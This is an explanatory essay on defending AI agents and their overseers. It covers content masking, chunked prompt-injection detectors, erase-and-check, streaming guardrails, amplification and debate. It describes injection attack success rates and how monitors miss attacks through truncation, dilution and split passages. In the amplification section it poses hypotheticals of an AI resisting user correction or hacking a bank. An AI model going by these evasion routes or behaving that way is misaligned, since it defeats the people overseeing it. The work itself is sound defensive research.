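A web agent can't easily plan its actions before seeing a page, because it has to find the buttons first, and the same page may contain comments, reviews and advertisements by strangers. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) address this in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* by hiding the strangers' text and leaving the rest of the page visible.

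Their method uses the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of nested elements from which a browser draws a page. A site usually puts all its user comments in one kind of element and its menus in another, so the structure shows which regions hold outside content, whatever the text says. The site's owner marks which kinds of element are untrusted. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover all the untrusted elements.

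Before the agent receives the page, a script replaces each marked element with a placeholder that shows an identifier, such as "merchant-name:3". The script also masks marked elements that appear later. The agent still has the layout, the buttons and the owner's own text, and can click placeholders that work as links.

To learn something about a hidden element, the agent sends its identifier and a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. The software discards any answer that doesn't fit the type. It also allows at most five questions per element and ten options per list. Each element gets a separate call with a fresh context.

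On a webmail page, the agent could ask whether each email requests a meeting, then ask for the date and the hour as a number from 0 to 23, and fill in the calendar form. The summary is harder because it is free text, which fits none of the types. If the agent declares a task unsolvable, the software lets the quarantined model return text, but only after the user has seen the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and has approved or edited the answer. For our task, the user would have to check the summary against the emails, so it would not save them from reading the emails.

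Nikolić and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites they built. Half of the tasks required hidden content. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the typical cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attributed to less clutter on the page. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the agents solved most of 41 kinds of task, but declared four kinds unsolvable because those tasks required names, email addresses or file contents. With user-approved text, the agents did as well as those without masking.

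The attack test was small, covering twelve attacker goals on GitLab with the older Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. The agent completed every harmless task when there was no attack. The zero success rate with masking is less informative than the design, which rules out injected instructions as long as every label is correct. When the researchers left the attacked element unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded, about as many as with the warning.

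Labels are therefore the weak point on sites whose owners don't provide them. Nikolić and colleagues had a language model write the labelling rules from a copy of the page with all the text removed, so that hostile text couldn't influence them. Of the element types that the model or a person marked as untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. A single miss voids the guarantee, so miss rates that would be good for a detector are not good enough here.

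Masking also relies on the site's owner being honest, and it can't prevent false answers of the right type. If the agent is checking hidden projects to find the user's, a hostile entry might produce a false yes, and the agent would then work on the wrong project. The researchers suggest checking all candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

### What a narrow task leaves out

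All these designs work by withholding context, and a model without context can't judge what its work is for. The quarantined model that summarises the emails does not need to be told who asked for the summary or who will receive it. Multi-CaMeL can restrict a sub-agent even more. In one example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a messaging agent's planner is instructed to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and both are in variables it can't read. This protects well against injection, but the planner can't detect that the content is confidential or that the recipient is the wrong person.

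Reading the content would not always be enough either. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an action's content can't show whether anyone authorised it. One of them reviewed all 45 injected tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible legitimate reason for every one. For instance, adding an outsider to a software project as an owner is an attack if the instruction came from a web page, but routine if the company has just hired that person as technical lead. To tell the difference, a checker needs to know who gave the command, whether the overall goal is permitted, whether the action serves that goal, and whether the information may go where the agent is sending it. A sub-agent with one narrow instruction may not know any of this.

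The loss of context also causes ordinary mistakes. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the machine or period in the request and returned data for a similar one. The orchestrator had written its program before the reply arrived, so it continued with the wrong data. The sub-agent may have lacked the context to show how much the exact machine mattered, and the orchestrator's planner, which had the full request, never read the reply.

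CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user is honest. They protect the user's plan from outside interference, even if the plan is harmful. A sub-agent that pays one invoice from the sham supplier has as little evidence of fraud as the reviewer who saw the invoices one at a time, so a person can hide a harmful plan by dividing it into narrow tasks for several agents.

### Restricting the worker but not the overseer

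In all of these designs, the overseer can see more than the model that chooses the actions. The designs work by keeping untrusted text away from that model, and a monitor does not have to choose any actions. Suppose a monitor reads the user's request, all three emails and every tool call, and can only block an action or raise an alarm. A hostile email might trick it into raising a false alarm or missing an attack, but couldn't add a line to a CaMeL program or change a label in FIDES.

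Some components of these systems already have access to more information than the planner. CaMeL's interpreter handles every value in the program, and Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could easily keep the full labelled history and check rules about sequences of actions. But these components apply fixed rules and don't assess whether the work as a whole makes sense. Siu and colleagues want checks on authorisation and purpose at every step, over the agent's whole course of work. The experiments with CaMeL, FIDES and masking measured completed tasks and blocked injections, so they don't show how well a monitor with access to all the work would detect a harmful purpose.

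An overseer's powers matter more than what it can see. In Prudentia, a person can read an email that is hidden from the planner and endorse it as trusted. If the email is a harmless list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But endorsement puts the email's text into the planner's prompt, so if the person overlooks an injection, the planner is no longer protected from it. A monitor that can only block leaves that protection in place. If the monitor also sent the planner a written explanation, hostile text could reach the planner that way. In CaMeL's original software, which retries a program after a failure, even a refusal without an explanation can leak information through the pattern of failures.

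## Does scanning a long text in smaller chunks catch more?

Besides designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, many operators use a detector, a small classifier that flags likely prompt injections in incoming text, because they can add one without changing the agent or its model. For a long document, the software can split the text into chunks, score each one, and flag the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

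Scanning a long text in chunks usually catches more hostile passages than scanning it all at once. But it also flags more harmless documents, and these false alarms increase with the number of chunks.

### Why detectors read chunks

Many detectors can't read a long document in one go. The two open-source detectors documented in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* can read up to 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words, while a research paper can exceed 10,000 tokens. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

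If a long text isn't split, the software may drop whatever doesn't fit. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors as their documentation specified, with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Most of them discarded any text beyond the limit.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured how cutting off long texts affects Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as how urgent a message is. They placed the decisive passage at known positions in long filler text. When the passage lay beyond the model's limit, Laya got 26.4% of questions right, about the same as guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had read the passage. The software records that it cut the text, but not whether the missing part mattered. Although Laya isn't a security tool,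 a detector that discards text in the same way can't flag anything in the discarded part.

A higher limit solves this problem but not dilution. Suppose a detector gives each token a suspicion score and averages the scores. Each token in a 50-token hostile passage scores 0.9, and every other token scores 0.05. The average is 0.135 in a 500-token chunk but 0.054 in a 10,000-token document, barely above the 0.05 of a clean text.

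In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured dilution with probes, which read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts padded with code to as many as a million tokens. The table compares three ways of combining the scores of individual tokens.

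| Method | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging missed nearly every attack in the long prompts. Looking only at the highest scores caught them all, but a long harmless text has many chances to produce one high score by accident. Another version of this method did better, with 7.8% false alarms and 0.4% of attacks missed. Averaging over a short window that moves through the text largely avoided both problems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes probes for a model's output, also uses a moving average, so that one token with a misleading score can't flag a whole text.

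These windows lose less context than chunks do. The model computes each token's activations after reading the text before it, so the activations in a ten-token window can still reflect something from much earlier. A detector that receives one chunk has only the words in that chunk.

### Attacks in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection on four tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising email threads. Each task had 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The hidden text was meant to produce a result its author wanted, such as a high score for a paper.

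The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, but newer models were vulnerable too. With no defence, the most effective hand-written attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B.

The nine detectors did badly on whole documents. Three flagged every synthetic paper, hostile or clean, and two flagged none. PIShield had no false alarms on papers and missed 34% of attacks in them, but it missed 85% of attacks in emails.

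To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and changed only how much of the paper the model received. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Abstract and two sections | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Full paper | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

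MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in documents. PromptLocate finds and removes the hostile passage after a detector has flagged the text. The results for MetaSecAlign suggest that longer text weakens the model performing the task as well as the detectors that protect it.

The last row needs some caution because its figures are identical to the benchmark's averages over all four tasks. Elsewhere, the benchmark gives 0.56 for PromptLocate and 1.00 for MetaSecAlign on paper reviews alone, so the real increase on papers may be steeper. The test also doesn't show why length matters. Possible causes include dilution and the position of the hostile passage relative to the user's instructions.

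Shorter pieces should help if length is the problem, so Liu and colleagues cut each document into segments, ran the detectors on every segment, and counted the document as hostile if any segment was flagged. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer attacks but flagged more clean documents. No detector balanced these two errors well at any segment size.

### One false alarm is enough

Arithmetic explains much of this result. A 10,000-token paper makes 20 chunks of 500 tokens, or 50 chunks of 200. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of clean 20-chunk documents, as in the earlier example, and about 39% of clean 50-chunk documents (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep the rate for 50-chunk documents at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of chunks, or one in 5,000.

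The catch rate does not grow in the same way, because a concentrated attack occupies only one or a few chunks, however long the document is. The extra chunks add chances for false alarms but few chances to catch the attack.

Smaller chunks can make the catch rate look better even if the detector can't recognise an attack. A detector that flagged 1% of chunks at random would flag 18% of hostile documents split into 20 chunks and 39% of those split into 50. Going from 20 to 50 chunks would cut its miss rate from 82% to 61%, but its false positive rate would rise by the same 21 points. This effect could explain part of the improvement from smaller segments in LongPIBench.

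An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this also lowers the catch rate, sometimes drastically. Liu tested the PIGuard detector on tool outputs in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it flagged nearly three quarters of the outputs that contained an injection and 20% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections. Keeping the false alarm rate that low for a whole document of 50 chunks would require a much higher threshold still.

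A better detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on text similar to what agents read, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections at the same 1% false-positive rate. At its default threshold, it flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. At 0.7% per chunk, a harmless document of 50 chunks would still have about a 30% chance of being flagged.

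Errors are not really independent. In Liu's results, the 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 per task, and a task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. An older detector, ProtectAI v1, flagged 3.5% of outputs and blocked 12.4% of tasks, close to the 12% expected if errors were independent. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs, including one that only confirmed a password change, and blocked 59.8% of tasks, well below the roughly 71% expected with independent errors. One likely reason for the gap is that errors cluster, with some tasks triggering several false alarms and others none. If so, the calculation that assumes independence overstates how many documents the detector will flag.

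An operator who measures the error rate on different material can also underestimate false alarms. In Liu's test, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.0% and 0.6% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. In LongPIBench, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of clean papers. At 0.6% per chunk, a paper would need about 230 chunks, or well over 100,000 tokens, to reach that rate, so the number of chunks can't be the whole explanation. Either the detector flags academic papers more readily than tool outputs, or the two groups of researchers ran it differently.

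A second detector can also reduce false alarms by checking whatever the first one flags. If the first wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined rate is the 0.02% that 50 chunks require. The second detector will also dismiss some real attacks, and it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kramár and colleagues tested a related arrangement on whole prompts, in which a language model classified only the cases where the probe was uncertain. The language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

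### Erase-and-check

Rejecting a text because of a single flag can also support a proof. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to jailbreaks that add extra text to a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Its method, erase-and-check, makes many shortened versions of a prompt by erasing up to a set number of tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the method rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

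Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the method erases up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time. After 15 erasures, only the original request remains. If the filter flags that request as harmful, the method rejects the prompt, whatever the 15 tokens were. The certified catch rate therefore equals the filter's catch rate on harmful requests with nothing added, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter.

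A majority vote like RobustRAG's would work less well here, because only one of the shortened versions is certain to be the original request. Kumar and colleagues showed that a vote could cover additions of at most half the length.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra text. For a 100-token prompt that may include up to three added tokens, the method checks 3 shortened versions if the added tokens must be at the end, 297 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and 166,750 if they can be scattered. The researchers tested scattered tokens on only 30 prompts and erased no more than three tokens from each.

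Each version also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method accepted 94% of safe prompts, and accuracy fell faster when the erased block could be anywhere. A smaller filter, DistilBERT, did better after training on safe prompts with parts erased, accepting 98% of safe prompts and catching all the harmful ones. The detectors in Liu's study also worked best on text in the form they were trained on, so a detector meant for chunks probably needs training on chunks.

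A faster variant of erase-and-check tests a random sample of the shortened versions. When it tested a fifth of them, it still caught over 90% of attacks from one well-known algorithm, but it has no certified guarantee.

The safe prompts in these tests averaged only about 15 tokens. In a 10,000-token document, the method would need almost a million checks to cover a single block of up to 100 tokens. The certificate wouldn't apply to a prompt injection anyway, because it relies on finding harm in the text that remains after erasure. Erasing a hidden instruction from a paper would leave only a harmless paper.

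### Passages that cross a boundary

Splitting a document into chunks can also split a hostile passage, leaving part of it in each of two chunks. A 50-token passage at a random position has about a 10% chance of crossing a boundary if the chunks are 500 tokens long, and about a 25% chance if they are 200 tokens long.

Khan and T measured how accurately a model answers questions when it sees only part of the passage it needs. They placed passages of 20 to 60 tokens across the end of Laya's window. A version of Laya trained on long documents got 76% of questions right with the whole passage in view, 59% with three fifths of it, 48% with two fifths and 28% with none. Part of a passage can therefore help, but less than the whole. In a chunked scan, the next chunk would contain the rest of the passage, but not its beginning.

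Overlapping the chunks can prevent most of these cuts. If each chunk repeats the last 50 tokens of the one before, any passage of up to 50 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, though a longer passage may still be split.

Overlap increases the number of chunks. A 10,000-token document makes 20 chunks of 500 tokens without overlap, 23 with an overlap of 50 tokens, and 39 with an overlap of 250. With a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, the rate for the whole document would be about 18%, 21% and 32% if errors were independent. The real increase should be smaller, since neighbouring chunks share text and probably trigger some of the same errors.

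Scanning in overlapping windows improved accuracy for the released version of Laya, which handles long texts poorly. Khan and T used windows of 312 tokens, each starting 156 tokens after the last, and took the answer from the most confident window. Accuracy rose from 28% with the default cut to 40%, compared with 33% for one large window over the whole text. The scan needed 6 passes for a 1,000-token document and 11 for an 1,800-token one. Khan and T attribute the gain to the shorter windows containing less distracting text. They didn't test the scan on the version trained on long documents, which might gain less because it already handles long texts much better.

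No practical overlap helps against distributed harm whose parts are far apart.

A defence can also avoid chunk boundaries by processing the whole document. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to follow any instructions it finds in the text, but lets it write only one token. The method then removes the parts of the text with the highest attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of the input. Injections that strongly influence the model are therefore easier to find. In the paper's tests, attack success fell close to zero, and cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds. LongPIBench did not include this method, so it is unclear how it compares with the defences there.

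### Settings in deployed guardrails

Published settings for detectors and other guardrails vary widely. Meta recommends splitting texts longer than 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2 but doesn't specify an overlap. Sheltron, another detector in Liu's study, uses windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 768 tokens, so consecutive windows overlap by 256 tokens.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, software that checks what goes into and comes out of a language model, has settings for chunk size and overlap. These settings apply to the model's answers, not to incoming documents. The software checks an answer in chunks while the model is still writing, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default and two alternatives.

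| Configuration | New tokens per chunk | Tokens carried over | Checks for a 1,000-token answer | User sees text before the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| Low-latency | 50 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Safety-first | 300 | 75 | 4 | No |

After the first chunk, each check covers 250 tokens under the default, 70 under the low-latency configuration and 375 under the safety-first one. The low-latency configuration therefore gives each check the least context and requires the most checks. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, this configuration would wrongly stop about 18% of harmless 1,000-token answers, and the default would stop about 5%.

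NVIDIA's developer post *Stream Smarter and Safer* says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens provide better context, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay but risk missing violations that span several chunks. Carrying tokens over from one chunk to the next is meant to help catch these violations, but the 50 tokens carried over amount to only a sentence or two.

Under NVIDIA's default, a failed check stops the answer, but the user has already received the text that failed. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar product that, by default, finishes all its checks before the user sees any output. Developers can turn on streaming if they accept less safety for more speed.

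## Can a human overseer be protected by seeing only small pieces?

Hostile text can mislead people as well as models. A human overseer of an AI system might read a clever but false argument, or a threat, and start approving things they should reject. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed protecting the overseer with a strict form of context isolation. The overseer would see only very short messages, which leave little room for manipulation.

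### Iterated amplification

The proposal is part of iterated amplification, a method that the researcher Paul Christiano designed for training AI on tasks too hard for one person to judge. The method alternates between amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model, each handling part of the question. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, with less computation. Copies of the new model then assist the person in the next round.

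Suppose the first model is as good as one person, and the person always has ten copies of the latest model to help. Together they can do the work of 11 people. If distillation were perfect, the next team could do the work of 111 people (one person and ten models that each do the work of 11), and the one after that 1,111.

However, all these imaginary people have the same weaknesses. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes the fear that a single input could corrupt one copy of the overseer, which could then corrupt others. A vote among the copies would not help because, as Christiano points out in *Universality and security amplification*, ten copies that read the same persuasive argument will all go wrong. He uses the term security amplification for the problem of combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

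### Why short messages might be safe

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. A message that reliably corrupts a careful person probably has to be fairly complex.
2. A group can answer a complex question by breaking it into simpler ones, until it reaches questions too simple to break down further.
3. If even the simplest corrupting message is more complex than these basic questions, the group can avoid showing any member a corrupting message.
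4. An attacker therefore needs a more complex input to corrupt the group than to corrupt one person. Building groups out of groups raises the requirement again.

Christiano defines the complexity of a question *Q* as *k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the chance that *Q* would come up if a well-meaning person picked questions at random. In bits, a question with a one in 1,048,576 chance has a complexity of 20. Length matters only indirectly, so a two-page standard form that comes up often may have lower complexity than twenty random letters. He is sure this definition is not the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

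A limit lets developers test what falls within it. If every message contains at most 20 bits, there are only 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible messages. Christiano estimates that ten people, each writing one test question every 30 seconds, could produce about two million a year, so they could cover all the 20-bit messages in about six months. He thinks even 100 million random questions would be easy to test, because testers can concentrate on those most likely to cause trouble. He would feel fairly safe relying on that many questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between these numbers attacks would appear. These are his intuitions, and no experiment supports them.

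Both limits allow very little input. Saunders calculates that 10⁸ possible messages cover any two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 10³⁰ cover about seven words. For a greyscale image, the limits are about 6 and 24 pixels. Saunders calls a person with such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much of the input as time allows, which is between 15 minutes and a day.

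The count also assumes that each message goes to a fresh copy of the overseer. An overseer who remembers two 20-bit messages has seen one of about 1.1 trillion possible pairs, which is far too many to test.

### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to do useful work with so little text. In this procedure, a message can contain labels that point to other messages. One copy of the overseer might receive the question "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and ask another copy "When did [a] happen?" without looking at what [a] stands for. The labels work much like $SUMMARY in the dual LLM pattern. Some copy eventually has to look at the original text, but it sees only a small part.

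A subquestion can be simpler than the original question because it leaves out information. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could also come from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" and many other questions. Suppose each question leads to *N* subquestions. By Christiano's calculation, a subquestion is simpler than the original if the original makes up no more than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to that subquestion. With 16 subquestions, that is 1/32, so each subquestion has to drop about 5 bits of information about the original.

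Christiano has since concluded that meta-execution can't provide security amplification on its own, although he still finds the basic approach plausible.

### What gets lost between the pieces

A person can have skills they can't explain. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of a fluent translator, who draws on years of experience with whole sentences and can't use most of it if they see only two words at a time.

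Christiano accepts this loss and would break the task down anyway. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the system can learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators. But he acknowledges that using those sources brings back some of the risk.

It remains unclear whether enough of these limited overseers could solve hard problems together. Saunders points out that if an overseer can receive only a finite set of messages, developers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table of those responses. Anyone who doubts that many copies of this table could do a task should therefore also doubt that many low-bandwidth overseers could.

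Part of Christiano's evidence that small pieces could be enough is a game about what a picture shows, which Saunders quotes. One player might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this with claims about lines and angles. The dispute narrows until it is about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily. In the comments on Saunders's post, Wei Dai replied that this works only if people can say what distinguishes the categories. Most people, for example, can tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

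Low-bandwidth oversight therefore protects the overseer by giving up much of the human judgement that made a human overseer attractive. Saunders became more nervous about iterated amplification after working through this trade-off. Another comment suggests using a high-bandwidth system once, to design the low-bandwidth one. But if a hostile input had corrupted the high-bandwidth system, the design it produced could contain the same input and corrupt the people who check it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains more generally that Christiano's answers to individual objections seem to make other difficulties worse, and that no concrete version of the proposal solves them all at once.

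### Acceptable answers, harmful result

Even if no message corrupts anyone, the group can still do harm. In Christiano's example, a system decides what to do by asking "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks innocent, and an honest overseer could answer both. But the first answer only approximates the user's values, and the second question treats that approximation as the goal. If the user later tries to correct the system, this would interfere with that goal, so the best behavior by this standard might be to resist the correction.

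In discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano suggested changing the second question to "Given a best guess about the user's values, what should the system do?" This wording leaves room for the guess to be wrong and for the system to ask the user. However, the people who break down the tasks would have to recognise the difference. Christiano says this takes more than good sense and will probably require progress in the theory of what makes AI systems resist correction.

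Wei Dai thinks the problem is more fundamental, because knowing how to be helpful may be a skill like translation. An overseer who sees only fragments could take requests too literally. A system asked to make money might hack into a bank because no one who saw a fragment knew that the user would object. Christiano sees this as a lack of competence rather than an attempt to work against the user. He hopes to find a small set of basic reasoning steps that never leads to such attempts and becomes more competent with amplification, but nobody has found one yet.

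### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The non-profit Ought studied the conditions under which a group can do complex thinking if each person has minimal context (*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*). It called this factored cognition.

Ought (2020) tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure either way. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

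Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Ought got this result by choosing the best settings after seeing the data. At a more ordinary setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims. A simpler version with quotes but no subclaims did nearly as well at its own best settings, so the experiment doesn't show that further splitting helped.

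The best settings also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, partly because one doubtful step is enough to reject a claim, just as one flagged chunk is enough to reject a document.

Some false claims got through because the evidence against them was spread across the review. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". Other remarks in the review made it clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quote conveyed this. Ought notes that a quote could be only about 200 characters long, while the context needed to correct a misleading one could be spread over 5,000. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason, since a whole paragraph might make it clear that the critic liked a film even though none of its sentences did.

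In a separate experiment, groups worked on maths problems in relay. According to *Solving math problems by relay*, the groups did not find this easy, but it is unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the difficulty. Neither experiment tested the security argument, because no one searched for messages that would corrupt a participant.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

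*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related way to help a human judge. Two AI systems make short statements for and against an answer, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, the debaters divide a claim into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and divide that again. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps and each round halves it, the judge has to check only the one step left after 20 rounds.

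This can save a lot of reading. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a chain of reasoning may be short for an AI but impossibly long when written out in steps a person can check. But the method relies on the honest debater knowing where to look.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people that showed how this protection can fail. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong without being able to say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

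They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these statements must be false, but to identify it the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no efficient method is known. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will almost certainly contain no factor, and the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

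The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. If each step in a 10,000-step argument has an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. Barnes and Christiano found that, in one set of honest arguments, a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

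Unlike distributed harm, an obfuscated argument contains a faulty step, which a judge who checked every step would eventually find. Checking each of the sham supplier's invoices separately would still reveal nothing. But if an argument has too many steps to check, the judge is in a similar position in practice. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument, and that the problem may limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

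### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains if this is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim, and the human judges only the last piece.

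Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and the human then checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The average gain is zero, so the prover does not benefit from hiding the flaw.

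Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. An honest prover that can answer every subquestion and has a stable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to what it would earn from its correct answers alone. The second guarantee doesn't require a stable argument, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

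Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight, chosen at random, actually showed the opposite, the majority would be gone. Each of the eight would have only a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 10, because one error at a random step always breaks it.

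A true argument that isn't stable will usually lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain steps all being right. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

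The guarantees weaken as debates get longer. After *d* rounds of division, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For the argument with 1,048,576 steps, where each round splits a claim into two halves that must both be right, *ρ* is 2 and *d* is 20, so the reward is about one two-millionth. The estimator must be accurate enough to detect such a small reward, and the bound on its computation grows with the square of that accuracy. The bound also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. A trained estimator might need far less computation than the bound, but the paper contains only proofs, not experiments. The protocol saves most when an argument has many subclaims per round and *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims, as when many independent pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

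The proof also assumes that the human always judges the last piece correctly. It covers an AI that divides an argument misleadingly, but not a last piece that manipulates the human. Ruling out such manipulation would still require something like Christiano's tests of every short message.

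## What did network security learn from attacks split across packets?

The overseers in Christiano's proposal see only small pieces because he wants to protect them. All data on computer networks travels in small pieces, and engineers have worked since the 1990s on security monitors that reassemble the pieces. The engineers learned that a monitor can receive every piece of an attack and still miss it if it assembles the pieces differently than the target computer does.

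### Packets, fragments and reassembly

Computers send data across the internet in packets, which are blocks of data with a header that contains the sender's and recipient's addresses. Every link on the route has a maximum packet size, and a packet that exceeds it has to travel as several smaller packets, called fragments. The receiving computer then rebuilds the original packet, which is called reassembly.

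Packet fragments carry the information needed to reassemble them. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017), the current standard for the newer version of the protocol, requires each fragment to have an identification number that matches the other fragments of the same packet, an offset that gives its position, and a flag that shows whether more fragments follow.

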